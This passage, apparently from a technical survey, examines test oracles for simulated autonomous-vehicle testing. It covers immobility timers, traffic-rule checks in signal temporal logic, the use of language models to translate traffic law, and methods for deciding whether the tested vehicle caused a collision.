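Suppose the tested vehicle stops as a light turns red. The light stays red for 40 seconds, and the vehicle stays still for another 50 seconds at a clear junction before driving on. The halt lasts 90 seconds, but the timer does not count the time at the red light, so it reaches only 50 and does not report immobility. Without this exception, it would report immobility after 60 seconds, when the light had been green for only 20. The halt in run 3 of the invented campaign also lasted 90 seconds, but it counted as a failure because no part of it was due to a red light.

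The result can depend on whether a legitimate stop pauses the timer or resets it. A vehicle might halt for 35 seconds on green, wait through 40 seconds of red, and then stand for another 35 seconds on green. A timer that pauses during the red light reaches 70 seconds and reports the vehicle, while one that resets never gets past 35. Pausing is the better choice here because the vehicle wasted 70 seconds of green light. Kim and colleagues do not specify which method DriveFuzz uses.

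The timer should take the colour of the light from the simulator, never from the driving system. Behavior Agent treated stop signs as red lights and waited indefinitely for them to turn green, so a timer that used its reading would never have flagged the failure. Newer systems make similar mistakes. *Drivora* (Cheng, Briand and Zhou, 2026) describes a driving system based on a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together. The system stood still for a long time because it mistook a speed-limit sign for a stop sign.

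### Blocked roads, queues and cautious driving

Stopping may be the best option for a car facing a blocked road. The lane data in one CARLA map listed a dead end behind gas tanks as a valid lane, and the tested vehicle got stuck there. Autoware also stopped permanently because it misread the road at the bottom of a steep descent, and Behavior Agent stopped indefinitely for a vehicle standing on the pavement.

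The timer reports all three halts in the same way. The simulator's list of objects helps tell them apart, because the tanks were in the vehicle's path, the other vehicle was beside it, and there was nothing at the bottom of the descent. Reporting every such halt with this information attached is safer than excusing any car that has detected an obstacle, since that exception would hide the two perception defects.

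A tested vehicle waiting in a queue should be excused only while the vehicle at the front has a legitimate reason to wait, such as a red light. Excusing it whenever the vehicle ahead is stationary is too lenient, because DriveFuzz can place a vehicle that never moves, and the tested vehicle could wait behind it indefinitely. The stricter rule also catches deadlocks. Cheng and colleagues ran several vehicles under the same driving system and found three that blocked one another. They point out that a test with a single automated vehicle could not have revealed the deadlock. Following such a queue leads back to the starting vehicle without reaching one that has a legitimate reason to wait, so the timer keeps counting.

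Excessive caution is harder to detect. A car turning left across oncoming traffic should wait for a safe gap. If vehicles arrive every 5 seconds and the turn takes 6, it may have to wait for minutes. The fuzzer can create this situation by adding traffic in every cycle. A program can distinguish necessary waiting from excessive caution by recording the gaps between oncoming vehicles. If the car lets several 12-second gaps pass, the delay is no longer due to traffic.

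The timer can also miss an overly cautious car that occasionally moves a little. If the car stands for 55 seconds, creeps forward a metre and stands for another 55 seconds, the timer resets each time it moves. The tester can catch this by requiring a minimum amount of progress, such as 10 metres in any two minutes, not counting legitimate stops.

The run must also last long enough for the timer to go off. *Teach-to-Crash* ends each run after at most 60 seconds, which is reasonable for a study of collisions but too short for a 60-second immobility timer to go off.

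### Testing the checks with injected errors

Oracles are programs, so they can have defects too. To test theirs, Kim and colleagues caused each kind of misbehaviour in 100 scenarios and counted how many the oracles reported.

| Misbehaviour | Injected error | Reported | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Another vehicle drives into the back of the tested vehicle | 100 | 0 |
| Speeding | Target speed above the limit | 100 | 0 |
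| Running a red light | Traffic-light detection switched off | 100 | 0 |
| Immobility | Control module switched off | 100 | 0 |
| Crossing lane markings | Steering forced to the left | 96 | 4 |

They attributed the four misses to a known problem in CARLA's lane sensor. They also reviewed the reports by hand and found no false alarms.

This is good evidence that the oracles work on plain cases, but weaker evidence that they work on others, because the injected errors are so obvious. A fast car hitting another from behind produces a large, direct contact, whereas the collisions that the sensor missed in *ICSFuzz* were mostly grazes. Even for rear-end collisions, 100 successes don't rule out a small miss rate. If the sensor missed 3% of them, it would still detect 100 in a row about 5% of the time, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

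The finding on false alarms is similarly limited because every scenario contained misbehaviour by design, so a report was nearly always correct. Measuring the oracles' false alarm rate requires drives in which nothing goes wrong. In the immobility test, the car had no working controls and could not move, so the test does not show whether the timer avoids reporting a car that is waiting at a red light or in a queue.

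Pairs of nearly identical cases on either side of a rule would test it more severely. For the decision sheet, they might include these:

| Rule | Should produce a report | Should not produce a report |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | A front corner brushes a bicycle | The car passes the bicycle with 5 centimetres to spare |
| Time limit | 61 seconds at a clear green light | 59 seconds at a clear green light |
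| Red-light exception | 40 seconds of red, then 61 of green | 120 seconds of red |
| Queue exception | Waiting behind an abandoned car with a free lane alongside | Waiting in a queue at a red light |

### Driving quality as an oracle

A car can weave from side to side without hitting anything, crossing a line or stopping. DriveFuzz uses measures of rough driving only to choose its next scenario. *Quality Metrics and Oracles for Autonomous Vehicles Testing* (Jahangirova, Stocco and Tonella, 2021) investigates whether such measures could serve as oracles.

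They collected 126 metrics of speed, lane position, steering, braking and distance to other vehicles from research on human drivers, including many studies of tired or distracted drivers. They narrowed these to 26 before asking anyone to judge the driving, although the paper's abstract presents the 26 as those that best matched human judgement. They excluded metrics involving other road users, lane changes or traffic signs because the Udacity simulator, which they used for the study, runs a single car that keeps to its lane. They also dropped metrics that require a target value, metrics that appeared only once in the collected research, and metrics based on variance, which measures the same spread as the standard deviation.

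In the human study, 63 people rated video clips of 10 to 15 seconds on a scale from "very low" to "excellent". Agreement among the raters was only fair. Twenty-five of the 26 metrics correlated with the ratings on at least one of three tracks. The strongest correlation across all tracks was with the average distance from the centre of the lane (−0.64), meaning people tended to give lower ratings to cars that strayed further.

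Correlation with ratings on one track is a lenient standard for a metric, and some correlations changed sign between tracks. A larger average steering angle correlated with worse ratings on the lake track (−0.55) and better ratings on the jungle track (+0.47), which has much tighter bends. A fixed limit on that metric would penalise good driving on a winding road.

Jahangirova and colleagues built an oracle by setting a limit for each chosen metric. The oracle raises an alarm in any sector of the track where the car exceeds at least one limit. The simplest limit is the highest value that the unaltered driving system reaches. For example, if that system's highest average distance from the lane centre in any sector is 0.5 metres, the limit is 0.5 metres. With limits set this way, the oracle raises no alarms on the unaltered system. Lower limits catch more bad driving but cause some false alarms,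 so the researchers used a solver to find the best compromise.

They then damaged two neural networks for steering, DAVE-2 and Chauffeur, in 50 different ways each. They discarded every altered version that crashed or crossed a line, which left 28 and 33 that ordinary checks would have passed. The limits came from DAVE-2, and the test was whether they worked on Chauffeur. The results varied widely between settings:

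| Metrics combined | False alarms allowed on DAVE-2 | Altered Chauffeurs caught | Sectors with false alarms on the unaltered Chauffeur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 1 of 33 | 0 of 28 |
| 2 | 11% | 33 of 33 | 2 of 28 |
| 5 | 0% | 33 of 33 | 10 of 28 |
| 6 | 11% | 33 of 33 | 12 of 28 |
| 7 | 4% | 24 of 33 | 0 of 28 |

The reported summary, that the oracles catch between 73% and 100% of altered systems with 0% to 7% false alarms, holds for seven of the 28 settings tested. Those seven were identified from the results on Chauffeur, so a tester with a new driving system would not know in advance which setting to use.

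The two percentages also measure different things. An altered system counts as caught if the oracle raises an alarm in at least one sector. The setting with two metrics raises false alarms in two sectors for the unaltered Chauffeur, so by that standard it catches Chauffeur too. Only the settings with no false alarms distinguish the unaltered system from the altered ones over a whole lap, and the best of these caught 24 of the 33 altered systems.

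Later studies have used quality measures more cautiously. *XMutant* (2025) changes part of a road and compares the car's steering and its largest distance from the road centre with their values before the change, rather than with an absolute limit. This avoids penalising a car for steering a lot on a road that is winding in both runs. Naziri and Stocco look for near misses in uneventful runs and then vary the scenario around them, but count a failure only when a collision follows.

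Simpler limits remain common for pass-or-fail decisions. *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that a widely used limit for tests without traffic is whether the car leaves its lane or the road. How well that limit matches human judgement is uncertain. Birchler and Mohammed (2024) found in *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* that people's assessments of safety in passing and failing runs varied with the test's complexity and with whether they could interact with the car.

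When a test includes traffic, testers can also set limits on near misses. *SimFusion* counts a test as a failure if the car collides, comes closer than a minimum distance, or reaches a critical time to collision. Time to collision is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 10 metres behind another and gaining on it at 5 metres per second has a time to collision of 2 seconds. That is acceptable if the limit is 1.5 seconds, but if the limit is 3 seconds it is a failure, even if the car brakes smoothly a moment later.

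## Checking for traffic-rule violations

Checks for collisions, near misses and immobility miss a car that runs a red light at an empty junction, so DriveFuzz also checks for speeding, crossing lane markings and running red lights. According to Kim and colleagues, speeding played a direct part in about 30% of fatal accidents in the United States in 2018, crossing lane markings in about 8.5%, and running red lights in about 4%.

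### Threshold checks

All three checks compare the vehicle's state with a rule in every frame. The simulator supplies the state, and the map supplies most of the rule.

To detect speeding, the program needs the car's speed and the limit on that stretch of road, both in the same unit. If it compares a speed in metres per second with a limit of 50 km/h without converting the limit to 13.9 metres per second, it won't report speeding until the car exceeds 180 km/h. The map must also put each limit in the right place. If the map starts a 30 km/h zone 10 metres before the sign, the program wrongly reports a car that slows to 30 km/h exactly at the sign.

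*BehAVExplor* (Cheng, Zhou and Xie, 2023) checks lane markings by computing the shortest distance between the box around the vehicle and any line it must not touch, such as a double yellow line or a kerb. A distance of zero is a violation. A program that tracked only the centre of a car 1.8 metres wide would not report a violation until the car was 0.9 metres over the line.

The box also fits German law better. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn et al., 2026) uses 20 rules that German courts derived for the solid white line. One forbids the vehicle's body or cargo to protrude over a solid centre line. Another allows drivers to cross a solid line that marks the edge of the carriageway, so the map has to record each line's function as well as its appearance.

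A red-light check should test whether the light is red when the front of the car crosses the stop line. If it instead reports any car inside the junction during red, it will also flag cars that entered legally on green and are still clearing it.

| Rule | Needed from the simulator | Needed from the map | Easy mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | Speed in each frame | Limit on each stretch and where it starts | Mixing units |
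| Lane markings | Position, heading and size of the vehicle | Position, type and function of each line | Tracking only the vehicle's centre |
| Red light | Colour of each light, position of the vehicle | Stop lines, and which lanes each light controls | Reporting cars that entered before red |

### Signal temporal logic and the margin

Many traffic rules concern a sequence of events. A driver who stops for a pedestrian, for example, has to wait until the pedestrian has crossed. *Signal temporal logic* is a language for statements about measured quantities over time. It joins comparisons such as v < 10 with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", and a time range can limit each operator. With v as the car's speed in metres per second, a 50 km/h limit becomes

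always (v ≤ 13.9).

A program can compute how far a run was from breaking this rule. Researchers call this distance robustness, or the margin of satisfaction. At each moment the margin is 13.9 − v, and because the rule must always hold, the margin for the whole run is the smallest of these values. If the car's speeds are 12, 13.5, 15 and 13, the values are 1.9, 0.4, −1.1 and 0.9. The run's margin is −1.1, so the car broke the rule by 1.1 metres per second. A run with a top speed of 13.8 has a margin of 0.1. It passes, but because the margin is so small, a fuzzer can try small changes to the scenario that might produce a violation.

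The operators can also build in a tolerance. The formula

always (eventually within 1 second (v ≤ 13.9))

ignores a brief excess and reports only speeding that lasts longer than a second.

A simplified red-light rule, with distance in metres and speed in km/h, is

always (if the light is red, the stop line is within 2 metres and the car is not turning right, then eventually within 3 time steps (v < 0.5)).

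The margin of an "always" or "and" statement is the smallest margin among its parts, and the margin of an "eventually" or "or" statement is the largest. "If A then B" is treated as "not A, or B". Suppose the car is 1 metre from the line at a red light, and its lowest speed over the next three steps is 2 km/h. The stopping requirement has a margin of 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. The distance condition holds by 1 metre, so "not A" has a margin of −1. The rule's margin at that moment is the larger of the two, −1.

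This compares metres with kilometres per hour. If the tester switches to metres per second, the stopping requirement has a margin of about −0.42, which becomes the margin of the whole rule. The run violates the rule either way, but the units can affect which of two runs appears closer to a violation, and so which one the fuzzer develops. Dividing each quantity by a typical value first, such as the speed limit, makes the choice of units irrelevant.

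The formula is also less strict than the law, because a car that stops a metre past the line can still satisfy the formula.

### LawBreaker

In *LawBreaker* (2022), Sun, Poskitt and colleagues translated China's road traffic regulations into this kind of logic. Of the 60 rules they considered relevant, they could express 57 and test 24. They could express all 12 rules for highways but test none of them, because the simulator's maps lacked the necessary features.

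The formulas describe the road from the driver's viewpoint. The variable "trafficLightAhead" refers to whichever light the car is approaching, so the same formula works at every junction. An earlier tool required a separate formula for each scenario that specified the identifiers of its traffic lights and the positions of its vehicles.

LawBreaker first splits each rule into the different ways of breaking it. If a car must do c whenever a or b happens, it can fail to do c after a or after b. The 24 testable rules produce 82 cases. The program then runs 20 random scenarios and computes how close each came to every case it has not yet triggered. It keeps the closest scenario for each case, then combines and alters these to produce the next 20. Because the goal is to find violations, it reverses the sign of the margin, so a top speed of 85 km/h under a limit of 80 gives +5.

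This guidance helps a little. Sun and colleagues compared the guided search with random generation on three road layouts and two driving systems, using 420 scenarios per run. On average, the guided search triggered about 23 of the 82 cases, and random generation triggered 20. Some cases may have been impossible to trigger on those layouts.

Sun and colleagues tested versions 5.0 and 6.0 of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, in the LGSVL simulator. They followed Baidu's advice and gave Apollo the true positions of obstacles, so the results are weak evidence of how well it detects them. Version 6.0 broke 14 of the 24 rules, and version 5.0 broke 12 of the same 14. The cars sped through yellow lights when they had room to stop, or hesitated at a yellow light and then crossed on red. They also drove fast in heavy rain and fog.

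The paper attributes accidents to 173 of the generated scenarios. However, its stated criterion for linking an accident to a rule is only that the car crashed and broke the rule in the same run. A car that failed to signal and later hit something for an unrelated reason would meet this criterion.

Some of the formulas are also stricter than the law. Article 38 allows vehicles to pass on green, and to turn right on red if they do not hinder anyone, but LawBreaker's formulas require a car near the line to start moving within two time steps if nobody has priority over it. A driver who waits a little longer before turning right on red violates the formula but not the article. Sun and colleagues count standing still at a green light as a violation of Article 38 and describe it as inefficient driving. Standing still may well indicate a defect, but an immobility timer could detect it without classifying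 it as illegal.

### Language models as translators of law

Sun and colleagues wrote their formulas by hand, but several later projects use large language models for this work. One of them, *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (November 2026), still uses signal temporal logic but has language models draft the formulas.

*TARGET* (Deng, Yao and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to turn 98 rules from the Texas driver handbook into scenarios and matching checks. In three separate prompts, the model filled in a form with the weather, road type, other road users and expected behaviour, compared the form with the rule, and replaced its own wording with terms from a fixed list. It completed 90 forms without an error using all three steps, and 71 using only the first.

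The remaining errors mostly involved information that the text left implicit. For example, GPT-4 did not always infer that a rule about changing lanes needs a road with several lanes. It chose the right check every time, but it was choosing from a list that included "yield" and "keep lane". Deng and colleagues wrote the programs that implement these terms, so GPT-4 did not have to define yielding in metres and seconds.

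A modified version of CARLA supported 54 of the 98 traffic rules. Tests of four driving systems in 217 scenarios found about 700 problems, including rule violations, collisions and failures to reach the destination.

*LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer tool called SLaFE. A language model, GPT-4o mini, first describes the moment at which a driver breaks a rule. It then answers separate questions about that description, such as where the violation happens and what other road users must be doing. SLaFE uses the answers to build scenarios and to mark the area that the car must not enter under those conditions.

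In tests of three Chinese and seven US traffic rules on Apollo 7.0, SLaFE triggered violations of all ten. VioHawk, the best existing tool, triggered violations of nine, LawBreaker of two and DriveFuzz of none. DriveFuzz was unlikely to find violations of most of these rules because its traffic checks do not cover parking or giving way at crossings.

SLaFE's final answers matched those of two human reviewers for all ten rules, but only seven matched when the model answered everything in a single prompt. Ten rules are too few to rule out a substantial error rate. Ten people with computer science backgrounds rated the first-stage descriptions and gave lower scores to the details of other road users. When the law did not specify those details, the model sometimes invented a road user or put one in the wrong state.

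In a harder task, Zin and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to write their 20 German rules as programs in the logic language Prolog, and allowed it to invent new terms when the supplied ones did not fit. The model got 12 right when it translated the text directly, and 15 when the prompt first made it identify who must do what and describe the road scene. Every method they tried failed on three of the rules. One of these forbids drivers from starting to overtake if the lane is so narrow that they would have to cross the solid line, and the programs failed to link the narrow lane to the prohibition.

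| Study | Text | Model | Translated correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | 98 rules from a Texas handbook | GPT-4 | 90 (92%) |
| Zin and colleagues | 20 rules from German court decisions | GPT-4.1 | 15 (75%) |
| Liu and colleagues | 10 Chinese and US rules | GPT-4o mini | 10 (100%) |

Filling in a form from a fixed list is easier than writing a program, so the percentages can't be used to rank the models. All three models are also well behind the best ones available in late 2026, which may make fewer mistakes.

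A correctly translated rule can still cause errors if the program applies it in the wrong situation. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to label 310 Chinese legal provisions with the conditions under which they apply. The model found 95% of the correct labels, but about 24% of the labels it assigned were wrong. Their system applies a provision only when all its labels fit the scene, so an extra label can hide a violation and a missing one can cause a false alarm.

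They also installed a compliance monitor based on this work in real vehicles at a national competition in China, with simulated traffic added to real roads. Of the 20 driving systems, 85% illegally crossed lane markings, and more than half failed to give way properly to road users with priority. Experts checked the monitor's results and found them accurate.

### Vague terms and different countries

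German law requires a following distance "large enough" to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (2025) uses a formula that makes this exact:

distance = v × t + v²/(2a) − u²/(2b)

Here v is the car's speed, t its reaction time and a its maximum braking. The speed and maximum braking of the vehicle ahead are u and b. If both vehicles travel at 20 metres per second and can brake at 6 metres per second squared, and the car takes 1 second to react, the required distance is 20 metres. If the vehicle ahead can instead brake at 8 metres per second squared, the distance rises to 28.3 metres. A gap of 25 metres is therefore legal only under the first assumption, and the statute does not specify which braking value to use.

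Other terms are harder to define precisely. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) quotes a definition of giving way that depends on whether other drivers might have to change speed or direction "abruptly". Sun and colleagues found a rule that drivers must obey ferry staff too vague to express, so they left it out. For such terms, Zin and colleagues' model often created a condition called "safe_distance" without defining it. The resulting program keeps the meaning of the law, but a tester still has to supply a number for the distance.

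Traffic law also differs between countries. China allows a right turn on red, but *General Hazard Detection* (2026) quotes a rule from the Australian state of Victoria that forbids drivers to enter the junction on a red light. A check written for China would therefore pass a turn that breaks the Victorian rule.

Traffic rules can lose their exceptions before they are translated. Liu and colleagues list the Chinese red-light rule without its exception for right turns. They also test Chinese and US rules together on a map of San Francisco. These choices are reasonable for comparing search methods, but testing whether a system drives legally requires the complete rules of one place.

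### Exceptions and conflicting rules

Some exceptions do not appear in the statute. *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) describes an analysis of German court decisions that expanded two written rules on the solid line into 16. One of the added rules lets a driver cross the line if an obstacle leaves no other way to continue and crossing creates no additional risk. A check based only on the written rules would report this lawful manoeuvre as a violation.

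Programmers can handle exceptions by giving each one a higher priority than the rule it modifies. *Connecting the Dots* (2023) does this for a planner that has to decide whether to cross a dashed line on its left:

- The line is normally not acceptable to cross.
- An object less than 20 metres ahead makes it acceptable.
- An oncoming vehicle less than 50 metres away makes it unacceptable again.

With a parked car 15 metres ahead and an oncoming vehicle 40 metres away, the last rule takes priority and the car must wait. The result still depends on the distances and speeds involved. If two vehicles approach each other at 10 metres per second each, they close a 60-metre gap in 3 seconds, which leaves little time to pass a parked lorry and return to the lane.

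Rules can also conflict without either being an exception to the other. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) ranks avoiding a collision above staying behind a solid line, and a solid line above a dashed one. In one scenario, the car is travelling too fast to stop for a stationary vehicle and can avoid a crash only by changing lanes. Under this ranking, the planner should change lanes, and a tester can use the same ranking to judge the run.

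People may disagree about how to rank the rules. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) considers a car that meets a vehicle driving towards it in its own lane and cannot avoid a collision. If all collisions count equally, the planner swerves and hits another vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path leaves more distance for braking. If causing a collision counts as worse than suffering one, the car stays in its lane and hits the oncoming vehicle. An oracle based on either ranking would reject the behaviour that is correct under the other.

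### Strict legal checks and good driving

Sun and colleagues call existing traffic law the gold standard for road safety until lawmakers write rules specifically for autonomous driving systems. The law covers far more than collisions, and testers do not have to invent their own rules. A strict check also finds dangerous behavior before it causes harm. For example, it can catch a car that regularly runs red lights at empty junctions before the car hits someone at a busy one.

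A car sometimes cannot physically obey a traffic rule as written. Under Article 38, only vehicles that have already crossed the stop line may continue on yellow, and LawBreaker's formula requires a car within 3.5 metres of the line to stop. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that is 3 metres from the line when the light changes needs more than 8 metres to stop, even with full braking. Continuing through the junction is the sensible choice, but the check reports it as a violation.

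Breaking a traffic rule may be the safest option. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes early work that treated traffic laws as obligations a driver could sometimes break with justification. Jian and colleagues favour explicit legal checks, but they also think future systems need a more flexible way to handle justified violations in dangerous situations.

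To accommodate both views, a tester can record every breach of the rules as written and let the simulation continue. The tester can then use the exceptions and rankings chosen before the test campaign to decide whether each breach counts as misbehaviour.

In a hypothetical run, the tested vehicle is travelling at 14 metres per second when it begins to react to a pedestrian 15 metres ahead. It swerves 40 centimetres over a solid line, with no oncoming traffic, and passes safely. Braking to a stop at 6 metres per second squared would take 16.3 metres, so the vehicle could not stop in time. Under a ranking that puts avoiding collisions first, crossing the line looks justified.

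The tester then finds that the vehicle was still 40 metres away when the pedestrian first became visible. With a reaction time of 1 second, it could have stopped in 14 + 16.3 = 30.3 metres without leaving its lane. The swerve was necessary only because the driving system reacted late. The collision check recorded nothing in this run, so only the report of the line crossing gave the tester a reason to look for the delay.

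## Deciding whether the tested vehicle was responsible for a collision

A collision check produces the same kind of report whether the tested vehicle hit another car or was hit by one. Kim and colleagues staged 100 rear-end collisions to test their oracle. Every report was correct, but the tested vehicle was probably not responsible for any of the collisions.

Responsibility involves two questions. One is whether the vehicle could have avoided the collision, which depends on speeds, distances and what its sensors could detect. The other is whether it should have been the one to avoid it, which depends on traffic rules and what people expect of a careful driver. The answers can differ, since a driver often has time to brake for a car that pulls out illegally, but the driver who pulled out may still be legally responsible if they collide. The law can also divide responsibility, as in the Chinese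 standard, which fails a vehicle that bears at least half. Most automatic tests give only a yes or no, and many check something easier to measure instead of answering either question.

### Position and speed at the moment of contact

One common method comes from nuPlan, a widely used benchmark for planners. It sorts collisions by how the two vehicles were placed and moving when they touched. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, use a version with five classes:

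| Class | Condition | Tested vehicle responsible? |
|---|---|---|
| Tested vehicle stopped | Its speed is below 0.1 m/s | No |
| Other vehicle stopped | The other vehicle's speed is below 0.1 m/s | Yes |
| Front | The other vehicle is ahead, and the gap is closing at more than 0.5 m/s | Yes |
| Rear | The other vehicle is behind | Only if the tested vehicle was changing lanes |
| Side | Any other contact | Only if the tested vehicle was changing lanes |

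"Ahead" means inside a cone 60 degrees wide in front of the tested vehicle, and "behind" means inside a sector 30 degrees wide at its back. The program detects a lane change only when the vehicle overlaps at least two lanes and has drifted more than 0.3 metres sideways relative to its heading. Requiring both prevents the program from classifying a bend or a narrow road as a lane change.

These rules are quick to apply, and two testers with the same data will get the same result. They work well for ordinary rear-end collisions but poorly at junctions, where the result does not depend on which car had a green light. Suppose the cone extends 30 degrees to each side and the program measures from centre to centre. Two cars, each 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, meet at a right angle, and the tested vehicle's front bumper hits the other car's side. The other car's centre is then 3.15 metres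 ahead of the tested vehicle's centre. If it is also 1.5 metres to the right, it lies 25 degrees from straight ahead, so this is a front collision and the tested vehicle is responsible. If it is 2.5 metres to the right, the angle is 38 degrees, so this is a side collision and the tested vehicle is not responsible.

Left turns cause a similar problem. If the tested vehicle turns across the path of an oncoming car, that car may hit its side. A turning vehicle moves mostly in the direction it is facing, so the program may not detect a lane change. It would then classify the tested vehicle as not responsible, even though that vehicle failed to give way.

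Collisions with pedestrians and cyclists always count against the tested vehicle. This is a reasonable precaution when they can react to traffic, but in this benchmark they only repeat recorded movements, so a simulated pedestrian can walk into the side of a car that has already stopped.

The classes also have little effect on the benchmark's overall score. Every collision ends the run, and a vehicle that has not reached its destination scores zero. A planner therefore scores zero if its vehicle is hit from behind on the way, even though it isn't counted as responsible for the collision.

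### Filtering out collisions with a stationary vehicle

*SoVAR* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler rule, counting only collisions in which the tested vehicle's speed is "not near zero". The paper gives no figure for this limit. The tool uses a language model to read US police accident reports, then rebuilds the accidents in a simulator with the driving system in place of one of the drivers. The other vehicles follow fixed paths, so they may hit a tested vehicle that is legally parked, and the rule is meant to exclude these cases. From 200 reports, the researchers obtained 25 collisions involving Apollo, compared with 4 from randomly generated traffic.

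*AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) counts the tested vehicle as responsible for a collision unless its speed is below 0.1 metres per second or a faster vehicle hits it from behind.

The three rules give different results for common types of collision:

| Collision | Distelzweig and colleagues | Guo and colleagues | *AETHER* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car hits the tested vehicle from behind at a red light | Not responsible | Not counted | Not responsible |
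| A faster car hits it from behind while it is driving straight ahead | Not responsible | Counted | Not responsible |
| It stops on a fast road for no reason, and a car hits it from behind | Not responsible | Not counted | Not responsible |
| A van runs a red light 4 metres ahead, and the tested vehicle hits it head-on | Responsible | Counted | Responsible |
| It turns left across an oncoming car, which hits its side | Usually not responsible | Counted | Responsible |

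All three rules handle the third and fourth cases badly. The tested vehicle had no room to stop in the fourth case and created the danger itself in the third. Kim and colleagues included an immobility check partly because a car that stops in the middle of a junction can cause others to crash into it. However, if another car hits it after 10 seconds and the run ends, a 60-second immobility timer never goes off. The responsibility filter then removes the collision, leaving the campaign with no record of the unexplained stop. Testers can prevent this by keeping the runs that the filter removes and checking why the vehicle was stationary.

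### Whether the vehicle could have avoided the collision

The simplest test of avoidability compares the available distance with the distance needed to stop:

stopping distance = v × t + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the braking deceleration. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car needs 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 metres to stop. If a stationary obstacle appears 20 metres ahead, the car cannot stop in time and hits it at about 8.7 metres per second (31 km/h).

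The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the assumptions | Distance needed to stop | Can the car stop within 20 metres? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.25 m | No |
| Reaction time of 1 second, as in the decision sheet | 33.75 m | No |
| No reaction time | 18.75 m | Yes |
| Braking at 9 m/s² | 20 m | Only just |
| Initial speed of 12 m/s | 18 m | Yes |

The last row matters if the obstacle came out from behind a parked lorry. A careful driver might have slowed down before reaching the lorry, so if the calculation starts when the obstacle appears, a tester may find the car not responsible even though it was already going too fast.

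Steering may avoid a collision when braking cannot. With a sideways acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the car moves 1.5 metres to the side in about 0.8 seconds. Including the reaction time, it travels about 19 metres forward before completing this movement. It could just miss a narrow obstacle if the road has enough grip and the space alongside is clear. A tester should therefore describe the original case as unavoidable by braking rather than simply unavoidable.

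Yang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AuthSim*, apply this kind of calculation to moving traffic. They object that many scenario generators reward other vehicles for any attack on the tested vehicle, including hitting it from the side or changing lanes just in front of it. Their generator divides the space ahead of the tested vehicle into regions according to how much time it has to react. For a vehicle ahead that keeps a constant speed u, and a tested vehicle that does not accelerate while reacting, the distance needed to avoid a collision simplifies to

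(v − u) × t + (v − u)²/(2a).

Setting t to zero in the formula gives the "danger distance", below which even immediate full braking is too late. The generator encourages other vehicles to enter the region just beyond this distance, where a prompt reaction can still prevent a crash. On average, its vehicles cut in 5.25% further away than those from existing methods. This suggests the scenarios are slightly fairer, but cut-in distance alone does not establish who was responsible for a collision.

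Another approach is to check how long the other vehicle was visible. In *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions*, Babikian, Ficsor and colleagues (2024) tested the driving system Transfuser in CARLA. They considered a collision avoidable if the other vehicle was within range of both the camera and the lidar for at least 90% of the last 60 frames, or 2.7 of the last 3 seconds. They excluded 141 of 3,730 runs for containing unavoidable collisions.

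The cars in this study drove at only 3 metres per second inside the junctions. With the reaction time and braking used above, a car at that speed needs 2.25 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 0.75 seconds. Requiring 2.7 seconds of visibility therefore excludes some collisions that the car had time to prevent. Above about 26 metres per second (95 km/h), the rule can instead include collisions that the car had no time to prevent, because 2.7 seconds is too short to stop for a stationary obstacle.

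The rule also makes the standard depend on the car's sensors. Transfuser's cameras cover 132 degrees at the front, so a vehicle approaching from directly behind never counts as detected, and any resulting collision counts as unavoidable. With a rear camera, the same collision could count as avoidable. This is sensible for judging what the software could have done with its data, but not for judging whether the whole vehicle is fit for the road, because a missing sensor should not excuse the vehicle.

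Babikian and colleagues also checked whether the tested vehicle had slowed down for traffic, using a comparison that could help in other campaigns. They reran each scenario ten times without the other vehicles and compared the tested vehicle's movements with those in the original run. If it had spent longer at some point on its path when traffic was present, they concluded that it had slowed down in response. It did not slow down in 546 of the remaining 3,589 runs, and 441 of these ended in a collision or near miss. Failing to slow down does not make the vehicle responsible, but the runs in which it had time to brake and did not slow down are good candidates for closer examination.

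Calò, Arcaini and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, searched for collisions that a path planner could avoid in the same scenario with different settings. Finding such settings is stronger evidence than a stopping-distance calculation, because the simulated vehicle actually completes the manoeuvre. This test can still hold the planner to too strict a standard, because the settings are chosen with hindsight. For example, settings that make the car wait for 20 seconds at a junction might prevent one crash but make the car useless in ordinary traffic. If the search finds no settings that avoid the collision, there may still be some that it did not try.

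### Reference drivers and UN Regulation 157

Regulators need a standard that does not depend on the abilities of the system under test. One option is a *reference driver*, a simple model of how a competent person would react. The tester runs the scenario with the driving system and then with the model. If only the driving system crashes, the tester holds it responsible for the collision.

UN Regulation 157, which entered into force in 2021, uses this idea for systems that keep a car in its lane on roads such as motorways. One requirement concerns a slower vehicle that cuts in and then keeps its speed. The system must avoid a collision if the other vehicle's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds and the time to collision at the cut-in is greater than

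closing speed/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds.

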